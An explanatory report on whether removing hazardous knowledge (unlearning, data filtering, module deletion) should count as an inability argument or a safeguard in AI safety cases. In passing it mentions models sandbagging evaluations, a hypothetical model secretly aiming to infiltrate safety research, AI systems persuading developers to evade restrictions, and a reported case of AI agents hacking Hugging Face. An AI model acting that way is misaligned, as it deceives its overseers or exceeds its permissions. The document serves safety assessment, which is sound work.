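# How much weight knowledge-removal claims deserve in AI safety cases

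## What is a knowledge-removal claim in a safety case?

A knowledge-removal claim is a developer's statement that a particular model does not hold particular hazardous knowledge. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of which concerns viruses, toxins or ways of attacking computer systems. Vaccine researchers and security engineers need this knowledge, but it could also help someone cause mass harm, so some developers try to produce models that lack the most hazardous parts of it.

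Suppose a developer is about to release a new model to the public through an online service. Tests on an earlier version suggested that the model could help a novice with parts of virology relevant to making a dangerous virus. The developer has since treated the model and reports that it no longer holds this knowledge. It now asks an assessor, who may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a reviewer inside the company, to lower the estimated risk. How far the estimate should fall depends on exactly what the developer claims and on the argument that claim is part of.

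### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The definition follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses it for the misuse of AI. Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a product against design rules. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. Critics say that a safety case can give false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and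 hard to review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

A safety case needs an objective and a scope. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The virology developer might adopt a threshold of that form. The scope of its safety case would be the online service, with the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output) kept on the developer's own servers. An argument that works for this scope may fail if the weights are released publicly, because anyone could then train the model further.

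*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument's internal structure using a notation of claims, arguments and evidence, and adds defeaters to it. In the virology example, the parts look like this.

| Part | What it is | In the virology example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the world, broad at the top of the case and testable at the bottom | Top: the service does not raise the risk of an attack with a virus above the threshold. Middle: the model lacks the knowledge a novice would need. Bottom: the model scores near chance on a virology test. |
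| Argument | The step from narrower claims to a broader one | A model that fails the test lacks the knowledge, provided that the test represents that knowledge. |
| Evidence | Results, records or expert opinion behind the lowest claims | Test scores, a record of how the developer treated the model, virologists' opinion of the test |
| Defeater | A reason why a claim may be false, or why its evidence may fail to support it | A short round of further training might bring the right answers back. |

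Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, and it holds only if the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. The virology case replaces a claim about harm with one about knowledge, then replaces that with one about a test score. Both substitutions have defeaters. The test may cover the wrong knowledge, the testers may have put too little effort into elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance), or a user might get the missing knowledge elsewhere.

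Safety cases differ in the kind of reason they offer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards in place.
- A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause great harm but will reliably behave as its developers intend.
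- A deference argument rests on the word of AI advisors that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more capable. Inability is the simplest of the four arguments, and developers often use it without naming it. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that anyone who cites a capability test as proof that a system is safe is making an inability argument. The virology developer's claim sounds like one too, although Clymer and colleagues classify knowledge removal as a control argument.

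### Three routes to removal

The phrase "no longer holds" can describe quite different methods. The developer may have changed a finished model, chosen what the model trained on, or confined the knowledge to one part of the model and then deleted that part.

Unlearning changes a finished model. In Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the method is a further round of training that minimises a sum of two terms:

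L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both terms concern the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to output. On hazardous text, L_forget is small when the activations are close to their original values plus a fixed shift. The direction of the shift represents ignorance. The researchers compute it by taking the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in some topic and subtracting those for a prompt that casts it as an expert. On ordinary text, L_retain penalises any drift from the original activations, and the constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues called this version CUT. A similar method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), shifts the activations in a random direction instead, and several later studies use RMU as their baseline. Much of the appeal of unlearning is that it costs far less than training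 a new model.

Data filtering acts earlier, by leaving hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Those documents are hard to find. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that frontier developers increasingly filter their data, but that the size of the datasets pushes them towards tools that need little compute, such as keyword lists and small classifiers. Hazardous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, and the same paper may help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. A stricter filter lets less dangerous text through but removes more of the biology that legitimate users want.

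The third route trains the model on the hazardous text but controls which weights it changes. Cloud and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one trial, they directed the training updates from 20 virology-related tokens (the word pieces in which a model processes text) to a fixed part of the network, which they could later remove. In Shilov and colleagues' refinement, text labelled hazardous updates only a reserved set of weights. Text labelled harmless passes through the model with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can update everything. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. If hazardous documents that the labelling missed also changed mainly those weights, this step removes what the model learned from them too, which a filter could not do.

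Two designs serve different versions of one model to different people. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) attaches small modules to a core network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The developer then switches modules on or off according to who is asking. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) starts from an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. The method copies the experts that are more active on hazardous text than on general text, and trains the model so that the hazardous knowledge collects in the copies. The developer then removes the copies before public release, while authorised users can have the full model.

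An assessor should ask how a method works, because its label can mislead. Cutting out the experts leaves some hazardous knowledge in the rest of the network, and Jin and colleagues clean it up with a light round of RMU, so part of their deletion is unlearning. In the design of Roland and colleagues, the virology module still exists on the developer's servers. The claim that the model no longer holds the knowledge then applies only to the version that ordinary users reach, and it depends on the developer keeping the module switched off in that version.

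### The other layers

Most developers would not rely on removal alone. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) divide safeguards against misuse into those that shape a model's capabilities, such as data filtering and unlearning, and those that gate access to these capabilities. Gating leaves the knowledge in the model but makes it harder for users to get.

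Someone who wanted hazardous virology information from the developer's service would meet several such layers. They would have to pass an identity check to open an account. An input classifier, a separate model that screens requests, may block the question. If the question gets through, the main model may still decline to answer because of its refusal training. An output classifier then reads the question and answer together and can still block the answer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in serious cases a report to the police. The identity check makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another name. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and retrains its models against them every day.

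### Removal and suppression

Knowledge is removed if the model's weights no longer hold it, and suppressed if the weights still hold it but the model fails to display it under ordinary questioning. Refusal training is the clearest example of suppression, and unlearning can unintentionally have the same result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told TIME in March 2024 that it is easy to test whether a model readily answers questions, but that such a test may not reveal whether the information has left the underlying model.

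There are intermediate cases between the two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes behavioural suppression, where the model's output changes but the knowledge may persist in full, from representation-level attenuation, where the knowledge is weaker inside the network but may still be partly recoverable. The difference matters to the virology developer because a model whose knowledge is only hidden may be safe with a casual user but unsafe with one who is persistent or has permission to train it further.

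Researchers tell the states apart with recovery tests, in which they try to bring the knowledge back by prompting, by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or by changing the model's internals. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers the simple case of a model that reports which attributes an input has and is then trained to stop reporting attribute B. Getting the model to report B again proves little, since it could be reporting B for every input. Recovery means that the model again distinguishes inputs that contain B from inputs that do not. Similarly, if a model starts to write fluently about viruses after removal training, it has recovered knowledge only if what it writes is correct.

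It is also a mistake to require that a model be unable to relearn removed knowledge. A model that never held the knowledge can still learn it from enough examples, so relearning alone does not prove suppression. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on a fixed sample of 512 text sequences from the removed field and then measure its performance there. They describe this as a limited adversary's budget and expect a larger one to partly restore the capability even in a model trained on filtered data. It therefore seems best to compare the data and computing needed to bring the knowledge back with those needed to teach it to a model that never had it. The developer has a good case if the amounts are about the same.

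### What the WMDP benchmark measures

The test score in the virology developer's evidence would probably come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 4,157 four-choice questions, according to Li and colleagues, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The biosecurity questions cover topics including dual-use virology, the reconstruction and editing of viruses, research on enhanced pandemic pathogens and the history of biological weapons. A model that guesses scores about 25 percent. Researchers usually also report a score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to show that the treatment has not simply damaged the model.

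The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge. Publishing questions about that knowledge directly would spread it, and the experts also removed whatever they judged too sensitive. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can pick the right answer about material close to the hazard. It does not test whether the model can plan anything or help a person whose experiment has failed.

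Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from low scores than from high ones. A model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may lack the reasoning to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps, but they write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that misuse would require. The virology developer needs this second inference, which is weaker for a model that has undergone unlearning. Nothing in particular would cause an unaltered model to fail questions it could answer, but unlearning can, and Li and colleagues note that an unlearned model might retain the knowledge without using it. A low score after unlearning therefore fits removal and suppression equally well, and only a recovery test can distinguish them.

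### Two uses of the claim

The virology developer can use its claim in two ways. It can rely on the claim alone, arguing that the model could not help a novice make a dangerous virus even if every other safeguard failed. The claim is then about what Clymer and colleagues call the pre-mitigation model, the model before safeguards are counted, which in their example answers every request. If the assessor accepts the claim, the developer no longer needs the classifiers and identity checks to control this part of the risk. Or the developer can present removal as one layer alongside those safeguards and ask for credit (a reduction in the estimated risk) because an attacker who gets past the other layers will find less dangerous knowledge in the model.

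Li and colleagues make both uses of unlearning. They write that an unlearned model, even when jailbroken, lacks the knowledge that malicious users need, which is the standalone use. They also call unlearning "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution", which is the second use. The developer still has to argue about what the model cannot do in the second use, since the AI Security Institute expects arguments from safeguards to usually rely on some claims of inability as well.

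The effect of a defeater depends on whether the safety case relies on knowledge removal alone or treats it as one layer of defense among several. If it relies on removal alone and somebody recovers the virology knowledge with a modest amount of fine-tuning, the estimated risk returns to its level before the developer treated the model. If removal was one layer, the developer loses credit for that layer but keeps credit for the rest, unless the recovery method also gets past the refusals and classifiers.

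## Does removal show inability, or is it one more safeguard?

The virology developer can present its removal claim as a standalone argument (an inability argument) or as one layer among several (a control argument). Goemans and colleagues write that inability must hold "even absent any safeguards". An assessor can therefore tell which argument a developer is making by imagining the safeguards gone and asking what the system could still do.

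Most safeguards are easy to separate from the model, because the developer could switch off its classifiers and drop its identity checks without changing the model. Removal is harder to classify because it is a property of the model's weights and also a measure the developer took to make the model safer, which someone else may be able to undo. The model fails the virology questions and looks incapable if the assessor leaves the removal in place, but it answers them if the assessor imagines the removal undone along with the other safeguards, which makes the removal look like a safeguard too.

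Unlike a classifier, removal is part of the model, but that does not settle whether it is a safeguard. Refusal training also changes the weights, yet the example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues starts from a model that answers every request, so they count refusals as a safeguard. The assessor also can't always compare the model with an untreated version. The developer may still have the predecessor of an unlearned model, but when a model was trained on filtered data from the start, no unfiltered version exists, and the developer can only estimate how much virology it would have learned.

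### The argument that removal can show inability

Bruce Lee, who works on unlearning, argues for the inability reading in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He would feel more optimistic about releasing imperfectly aligned models if they robustly lacked the details they could use to cause harm, and he writes that this would permit safety cases based on inability arguments. Lee sees other protections, such as monitoring and further alignment training, as one side of a contest over what a model can be pushed into doing. Removal avoids that contest if the capability no longer exists to be drawn out.

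Lee's example is a model with a secret goal of infiltrating AI safety research. If the model does not know where researchers hold discussions or what a test environment looks like, it can do less damage. Lee accepts that it might work these things out by reasoning, but he thinks developers would then catch it more easily, as long as models still reason in readable language. That relies on somebody reading the reasoning, so even in this example a control measure backs up the inability claim.

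The argument depends heavily on the word "robustly". Lee and his collaborators studied what robust removal requires in an experiment they call oracle matching. They trained a reference model on both wanted and unwanted material, and an "oracle" model on the wanted material alone. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the unwanted material, the student that had started from the reference model recovered the capability rapidly, while the randomly initialized student learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate as the oracle.

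A model can therefore behave just like one that never had the knowledge and still relearn it much more easily. Lee concludes that robust unlearning of a finished model may be impossible, or at least impossible without substantial resources. He thinks the methods that work are never teaching the model the material, or damaging the network until the underlying structure is gone. After such damage, the developer has to rebuild the wanted abilities through distillation, training a fresh model on the old one's outputs, and check that the unwanted capability does not return.

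On this view, the virology developer could make an inability argument if it had filtered its data or distilled its model into a fresh network, but probably not if it had run a low-compute unlearning method on the finished model. Lee also says that suppression may be enough for some threat models, depending on how severe the risk is.

### The argument that removal is a control measure

Under Clymer and colleagues' demanding standard for inability, a system must be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. It must also fail the relevant tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and keep failing as it learns or as people modify it while it is in use. They list knowledge removal, by filtering or unlearning, among their examples of control.

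In this method, the developer erases dangerous facts from the system, then repeatedly checks whether it has relearned them by fine-tuning it on related questions and answers. If it has, the developer resets its memory or erases the knowledge again. Removal of this kind resembles a monitoring system more than a fixed limit on what the model can do, and it may stop working when the developer stops maintaining it.

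Clymer and colleagues rate each of their arguments on practicality, maximum strength (how much confidence it could give an evaluator) and scalability (how far it applies to very powerful systems). Removal rates well on scalability because some attacks require particular facts however capable the attacker is. For instance, a system may be unable to carry out certain cyberattacks without knowing something about the server's operating system. On maximum strength, they rate removal "moderate" in the summary box and "weak - moderate" in the text, below the "strong" they give both isolation and monitoring, because many ways of evading restrictions need no special facts. An AI system might persuade a developer to help it, and it may be impossible to unlearn the skills this takes without damaging the model's general reasoning. They conclude that a developer must combine removal with other arguments.

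This low rating does not apply directly to the virology case, because the stated reason for it is weaker for human misuse. The passage is mainly about AI systems that try to get round the restrictions on them, whereas the virology developer is worried about a person. A novice who wants to make a dangerous virus needs particular knowledge, and persuading the developer's staff would not supply it. The reason for calling removal a control measure still holds, because a person with access to the weights can teach the model the removed knowledge again, and the developer may never find out.

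Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden matters here mainly because it helps to predict how much effort an attacker would need. Relearning alone does not prove that the knowledge was only suppressed, but if relearning takes little effort, an inability argument still fails. If a malicious user can easily teach the model virology, the model can help that user, whether the training revived old knowledge or supplied new knowledge. Hidden knowledge, though, is of no use to someone who cannot reach it.

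### Counting the same removal twice

An assessor who never decides whether removal shows inability or is one more safeguard may count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the virology model would pose 100 units of risk without removal or any other safeguard. Removal cuts the risk to a fifth, and the other safeguards together cut the remaining risk to a tenth. For simplicity, the example multiplies the two reductions, which assumes that they fail independently, though they may not.

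| How the developer presents removal | Starting risk | Reduction for removal | Reduction for other safeguards | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As inability | 20 | none | to one tenth | 2 |
| As a layer | 100 | to one fifth | to one tenth | 2 |
| As both | 20 | to one fifth | to one tenth | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, the developer uses the treated model's low test result as its starting risk, then also lists removal among its safeguards. Let R be the risk with no removal and no safeguards, r the fraction of risk that remains after removal, and s the fraction that remains after the other safeguards. The correct estimate is R × r × s, but the developer has calculated R × r² × s, which is too low by a factor of 1/r. The error therefore grows with the claimed success of the removal. It is fivefold here, and it would be a hundredfold if the developer claimed that removal eliminates 99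 percent of the risk.

Developers could easily count the effect of removal twice without noticing. A developer that filters its training data has only the filtered model to test, so all its capability tests already include the effect of the filter. Tests of the other safeguards can include the effect of removal too. Suppose that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, make 100 attempts to jailbreak the treated model. In 90 cases they get past the refusals and classifiers, but 80 of the resulting answers are too inaccurate to help anyone. The developer might report that only 10 percent of attacks succeed and attribute this to its refusals and classifiers, which stopped only 10 attempts. Removal caused most of the failures, so adding it as a further layer would count it again.

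The developer can fix this by stating which version of the model the starting risk describes. If the knowledge had already been removed from that version, the developer should not count removal again among the later reductions.

The two correct methods give the same estimate, but the choice between them affects which safeguards the developer can leave out. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 25 units. If the assessor accepts removal as inability, the model is acceptable at 20 units before any other safeguard, and the developer can argue for dropping its classifiers. If somebody then found an easy way to restore the knowledge, the risk would rise to 100. If the assessor had instead treated removal as one more safeguard and required the others to stay, the same discovery would raise the risk only to 10, provided the other safeguards still worked against the restored model.

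### A test based on effort

In the template of Goemans and colleagues, a risk model combines a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. Knowing the actor makes it easier to judge whether removal shows inability. This reference proposes its own test, which counts removal as inability only against actors who cannot undo it with the effort the risk model allows. Against all other actors, removal counts as a safeguard.

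Removal counts as inability against an actor if U is greater than E, where U is the least effort with which that actor could undo the removal and E is the effort the risk model allows them. Effort includes money, time, skill, data, computing power and access. An actor undoes the removal by getting a model that has the knowledge by any route, such as tricking the treated model into showing what it still holds, fine-tuning it, teaching it the knowledge again or obtaining an untreated version.

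Nobody can measure U directly. A successful recovery test shows that U is no higher than what the testers spent. A failed test shows only that the methods they tried did not work at that level of effort. The assessor should therefore look for failed attempts by skilled testers who spent at least E, and preferably much more.

The results depend on the method and on the actor's access to the model.

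| Method | What it takes to undo | Against a user who can only send prompts | Against someone who can fine-tune the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output suppression, such as refusal training | A jailbreak, or brief fine-tuning | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| Unlearning | Prompts that bring the knowledge back, or fine-tuning | Inability, if determined prompting fails | Safeguard, if a short round of fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
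| Data filtering | Teaching the model from new data | Inability, if the filter caught nearly all the relevant material | Inability only if the actor lacks the data, skill or computing power to teach the model |
| Module deletion | Teaching the model from new data, or reaching a version that still has the module | Safeguard, if the developer also serves a version with the module; otherwise as for filtering | As for filtering, if the actor has only the version without the module |

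If the test were applied strictly, refusal training would count as inability against a person who gives up after one refusal. No sensible risk model for mass harm would be based on such a person, so in practice refusal training still counts as a safeguard.

For unlearning, the answer depends on what access the user has. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, and that a small amount of fine-tuning restored it. Unlearning of this kind is a weak safeguard against a customer who can fine-tune the virology model. It may still amount to inability when the user can only type questions, which fits Lee's remark that suppression is sometimes enough.

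The test shows inability only for a particular actor in a particular setting. The user cannot fine-tune the model because the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service, and both of these are safeguards. The result therefore falls short of the standard of Clymer and colleagues, who imagine the system running on unmonitored servers, where the inability would disappear. It can still be useful, since a safety case covers a stated setting anyway. But the developer must list the private weights and the lack of a fine-tuning service as assumptions, and it cannot claim separate credit for them against the same user, because the removal claim already depends on them.

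Filtering does better against people who can fine-tune the model, because the only old knowledge they can restore is what the filter missed. How much better depends on the risk model. A lone novice may be unable to assemble suitable training data, while a well-funded group with trained biologists probably could. Goemans and colleagues point out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot effectively take the model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it, and that the safety case may therefore need more foresight. For such a model, E should reflect the methods and computing prices that attackers are likely to have in later years as well as at release.

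Module deletion can reverse the usual effect of releasing a model's weights, which is to weaken a safety claim. Anthropic's post describes the modular design of Roland and colleagues, which it calls GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). One training run with four optional modules gives 16 possible versions of the model. If the virology developer served several of these versions online, a malicious user might undo the removal by stealing a vetted researcher's account, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who had downloaded only the version without the virology module would have to teach it virology, which may be harder.

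Unlearning has a similar problem when the developer keeps the original model, because a thief who obtains that copy does not need to recover the removed knowledge. The assessor should therefore ask where the untreated versions are and who can access them.

### How developers and regulators treat removal now

Recent documents from researchers, developers and regulators mostly treat removal as one measure among several. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. They define capability control as setting hard limits on what a model can do, so that nobody can draw out a forbidden capability even by attacking the model. This aim is close to inability, but they regard no single layer of protection as sufficient and recommend combining three: control of the training data, including filtering; changes to the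 model through training, including unlearning and refusal training; and guardrails around the finished system. They use "control" more broadly than Clymer and colleagues, who reserve "control argument" for arguments that rely on safeguards.

Anthropic presents GRAM as a possible route to more robust access control, which also makes it a safeguard. The company says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. It describes the results as preliminary, and the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. According to the post, companies today limit access to dangerous capabilities through classifiers and refusal training. The statement about production models covers only GRAM, not data filtering, which Shilov and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use.

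OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also sets out four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert the company. The protections it discusses include alignment, monitoring, system-level controls and sandboxing, which means running a model in an environment that restricts what it can reach. None of these removes knowledge from a model. But this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would credit removal in a case like the virology one. The company had strengthened its safeguards after its own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and much of the post concerns models that act outside their limits rather than people who ask for dangerous information.

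The same caution applies to the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance on tasks, and not the release of finished models. The main parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI also recommends cleaning the training datasets, but the purpose is to stop models from earning rewards by cheating, so an assessor should not mistake this for removing hazardous knowledge.

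Data filtering appears in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

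The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits providers of models that pose systemic risks to suitable safety mitigations over the model's whole life. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example, along with changing the model's behaviour, giving access in stages, and offering tools that help other companies that deploy the model reduce the risks. Data filtering therefore has the same status in the Code as staged access, and its inclusion does not show that a filtered model is incapable of causing harm.

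The order of steps in the Code could lead to counting the benefit of data filtering twice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a sequence in which the provider evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add mitigations before going further. This works well for a classifier, which a provider can add after testing the model. But a provider filters the pretraining data before the model exists, so any test of the finished model already reflects the filter. Providers must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its mitigations before placing it on the market. If that report lists filtering, the AI Office should ask whether the risk estimate came from tests of the filtered model. If it did, filtering should not lower the estimate further.

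## What would a standalone removal claim have to prove?

If the virology developer argues that removing knowledge has left its model unable to help a novice make a dangerous virus, that claim has to hold without classifiers, refusals or identity checks. A low score on a virology test is not enough to establish it. The developer also needs several claims connecting the score to that conclusion, and any of them may be false. Goemans and colleagues worked through the connecting claims for a similar case, in which a developer says its model is too weak to help with cyberattacks.

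### The template for an inability argument

Goemans and colleagues start from the objective that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They state the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Tying test scores to such a number would suggest more rigour than the field has.

The developer then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list the conventional attacks and test the model on them. It cannot do this for attacks that nobody has seen, so it relies instead on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues raise two defeaters against this part. Harm might spread faster than the monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product.

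For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models and tests at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. In one example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the AI cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones. The developer's list of risk models may still be incomplete, since governments keep some methods of attack secret.

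Each risk model then needs proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities and another whether it can exploit them. The pass marks correspond to levels of human skill. The model counts as giving uplift if it lets the non-expert perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. To set the marks, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers lack a real attacker's motives. Because the company wants to release the model, evaluators may also pick tasks it happens to do badly.

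Evaluators then choose whether to run the model on the tasks automatically, run it with some human guidance, or give it to people and measure how much better they do. One setup cannot always replace another, because someone with technical skills could build an agent around the model that achieves more than they would by chatting with it.

The last step concerns whether elicitation was adequate, meaning whether a poor result reflects the model or the way the evaluators tested it. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons a result can be too low. Either the evaluators did not try hard enough, or the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They assume without further evidence that these cover all the important possibilities.

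In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template's claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. They also object to safety cases that deal only with deployment. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes do not crash. This criticism could help a developer that filters its data. Filtering happens during development, so unlike a developer that relies only on a test of the finished model, this developer can show an assessor what it left out, how it chose, and how many hazardous documents a sample of the remaining data contained.

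### Six premises for a removal claim

The template needs changes to fit the virology case, because the shortcut through the "easiest" risk models no longer works. That shortcut rests on the assumption that a model which fails an easy task will also fail a harder one. This is reasonable for a generally weak model, but removal leaves a strong model with a gap in its knowledge. The treated model might fail a basic question about viruses and still give expert help with a difficult laboratory problem that involves no virology. The developer therefore has to show that the gap covers whatever the harm requires.

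A complete argument for the virology developer would have six premises, where K is the hazardous knowledge in question.

1. The harm requires K.
2. The developer's list of what to remove covers K.
3. The model lacks K, even under the strongest elicitation relevant to the risk model, fine-tuning included.
4. The actor cannot restore K to the model or supply it from elsewhere with the means they have.
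5. Premises 1 to 4 stay true for as long as the model is in use.
6. The test results fall below the danger threshold by a stated margin.

The first two premises serve the same purpose as the risk models and proxy tasks in the template. They connect a harm to a body of knowledge, K, and K to a testable list. If the list leaves out part of K, the model may pass every test and still be dangerous.

Testers fine-tune the model for premise 3 to find out whether K is still in the weights, and for premise 4 to find out whether an attacker could put K there, even if the model had never held it. A model trained on well-filtered data could satisfy premise 3 and still fail premise 4. Premise 4 can never be absolute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards,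 so developers can only hope to make this onerous enough. The premise therefore has to name an actor and a budget, as the test based on effort does.

Premise 5 is much harder to defend for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot recall them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, whose weights it keeps private, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly and people were downloading more than three million times a month.

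The argument needs all six premises, so a developer cannot make up for a neglected premise with excellent evidence for another. An assessor who was 90 percent sure of each premise, and who treated the doubts as unrelated, would be only about 53 percent sure that all six were true (0.9 to the sixth power). The other 47 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance that the model would cause harm.

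### Defeaters and how to answer them

A defeater can target a claim, the evidence or an argument, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Suppose the developer claims its filter removed the virology papers and cites a low test score as evidence. Finding a thousand such papers in the training data would contradict the claim. A faulty answer key would discredit the evidence. Someone could also attack the argument by accepting the score and the answer key but denying that multiple-choice questions reveal what the model could explain in a long conversation.

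Each premise has at least one serious defeater.

| Premise | Possible defeater | What it attacks | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm requires K | A novice could cause the harm by a route that does not need K | The claim | A search for other routes by independent experts |
| 2. The list covers K | The experts left out a technique that specialists know but have not published | The claim | A second list, drawn up by people who have not seen the first |
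| 3. The model lacks K | The testers used only prompts, and the weights still hold K | The evidence | Fine-tuning by skilled testers who have correct answers to train on |
| 4. The actor cannot restore or supply K | The testers failed, but the actor has better data or more computing power | The argument from the testers' failure to the actor's | A test budget well above the actor's |
| 5. This stays true | The developer later adds a search tool, or trains an update on unfiltered text | The claim | New tests before each change |
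| 6. Results are below the threshold by a margin | A novice gets real help from a model that scores below the threshold | The argument from the score to the risk | Experiments with novices, or a wider margin |

When a defeater contradicts a claim, the developer can add the defeater's negation to the safety case as a new claim and support it with evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends this for what it calls rebutting defeaters. For premise 2, the new claim would be that the experts did not leave out any important unpublished technique, and the second list would be the evidence.

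Eliminative argumentation builds confidence by listing reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and resolving them one at a time. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score for the result, a "Baconian probability" written x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the total number in the argument. If the virology developer had resolved five of the six defeaters in the table, its score would be 5|6. Resolving another should raise confidence, but the method does not define by how much.

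The score can mislead in a removal case. A developer scores 5|6 whether its one unresolved defeater is that fine-tuning may restore the knowledge or a minor worry about the second list, but only the first could make the case collapse. A more diligent team can also look worse, because it finds more defeaters and might end up with 9|12. An assessor should read the list of unresolved defeaters and pay little attention to the count.

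Another framework, Assurance 2.0, formally accounts for unresolved doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a systematic search for defeaters, and the finished safety case records those the developer has answered. The framework has three perspectives on a case: whether the positive argument is sound, what could defeat it, and which doubts remain. Someone must explicitly accept the remaining doubts before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to AI and separates doubts about a case's logic and evidence from contextual doubt, which concerns outside conditions the developer does not control. Premise 5 involves much contextual doubt because the virology developer cannot know what virology datasets strangers will publish next year. It can only record the doubt, monitor for new datasets and say what it would do if one appeared.

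### Weak elicitation

How much effort testers must put into elicitation depends on the actor in the risk model. According to Goemans and colleagues, modest elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated actor, but a sophisticated one calls for the best methods available. These include careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through a task in many steps, and fine-tuning. Testers should refine these methods until they see no more failures caused by the setup and further work brings diminishing returns. They should also document the process so that an independent reviewer can check the transcripts.

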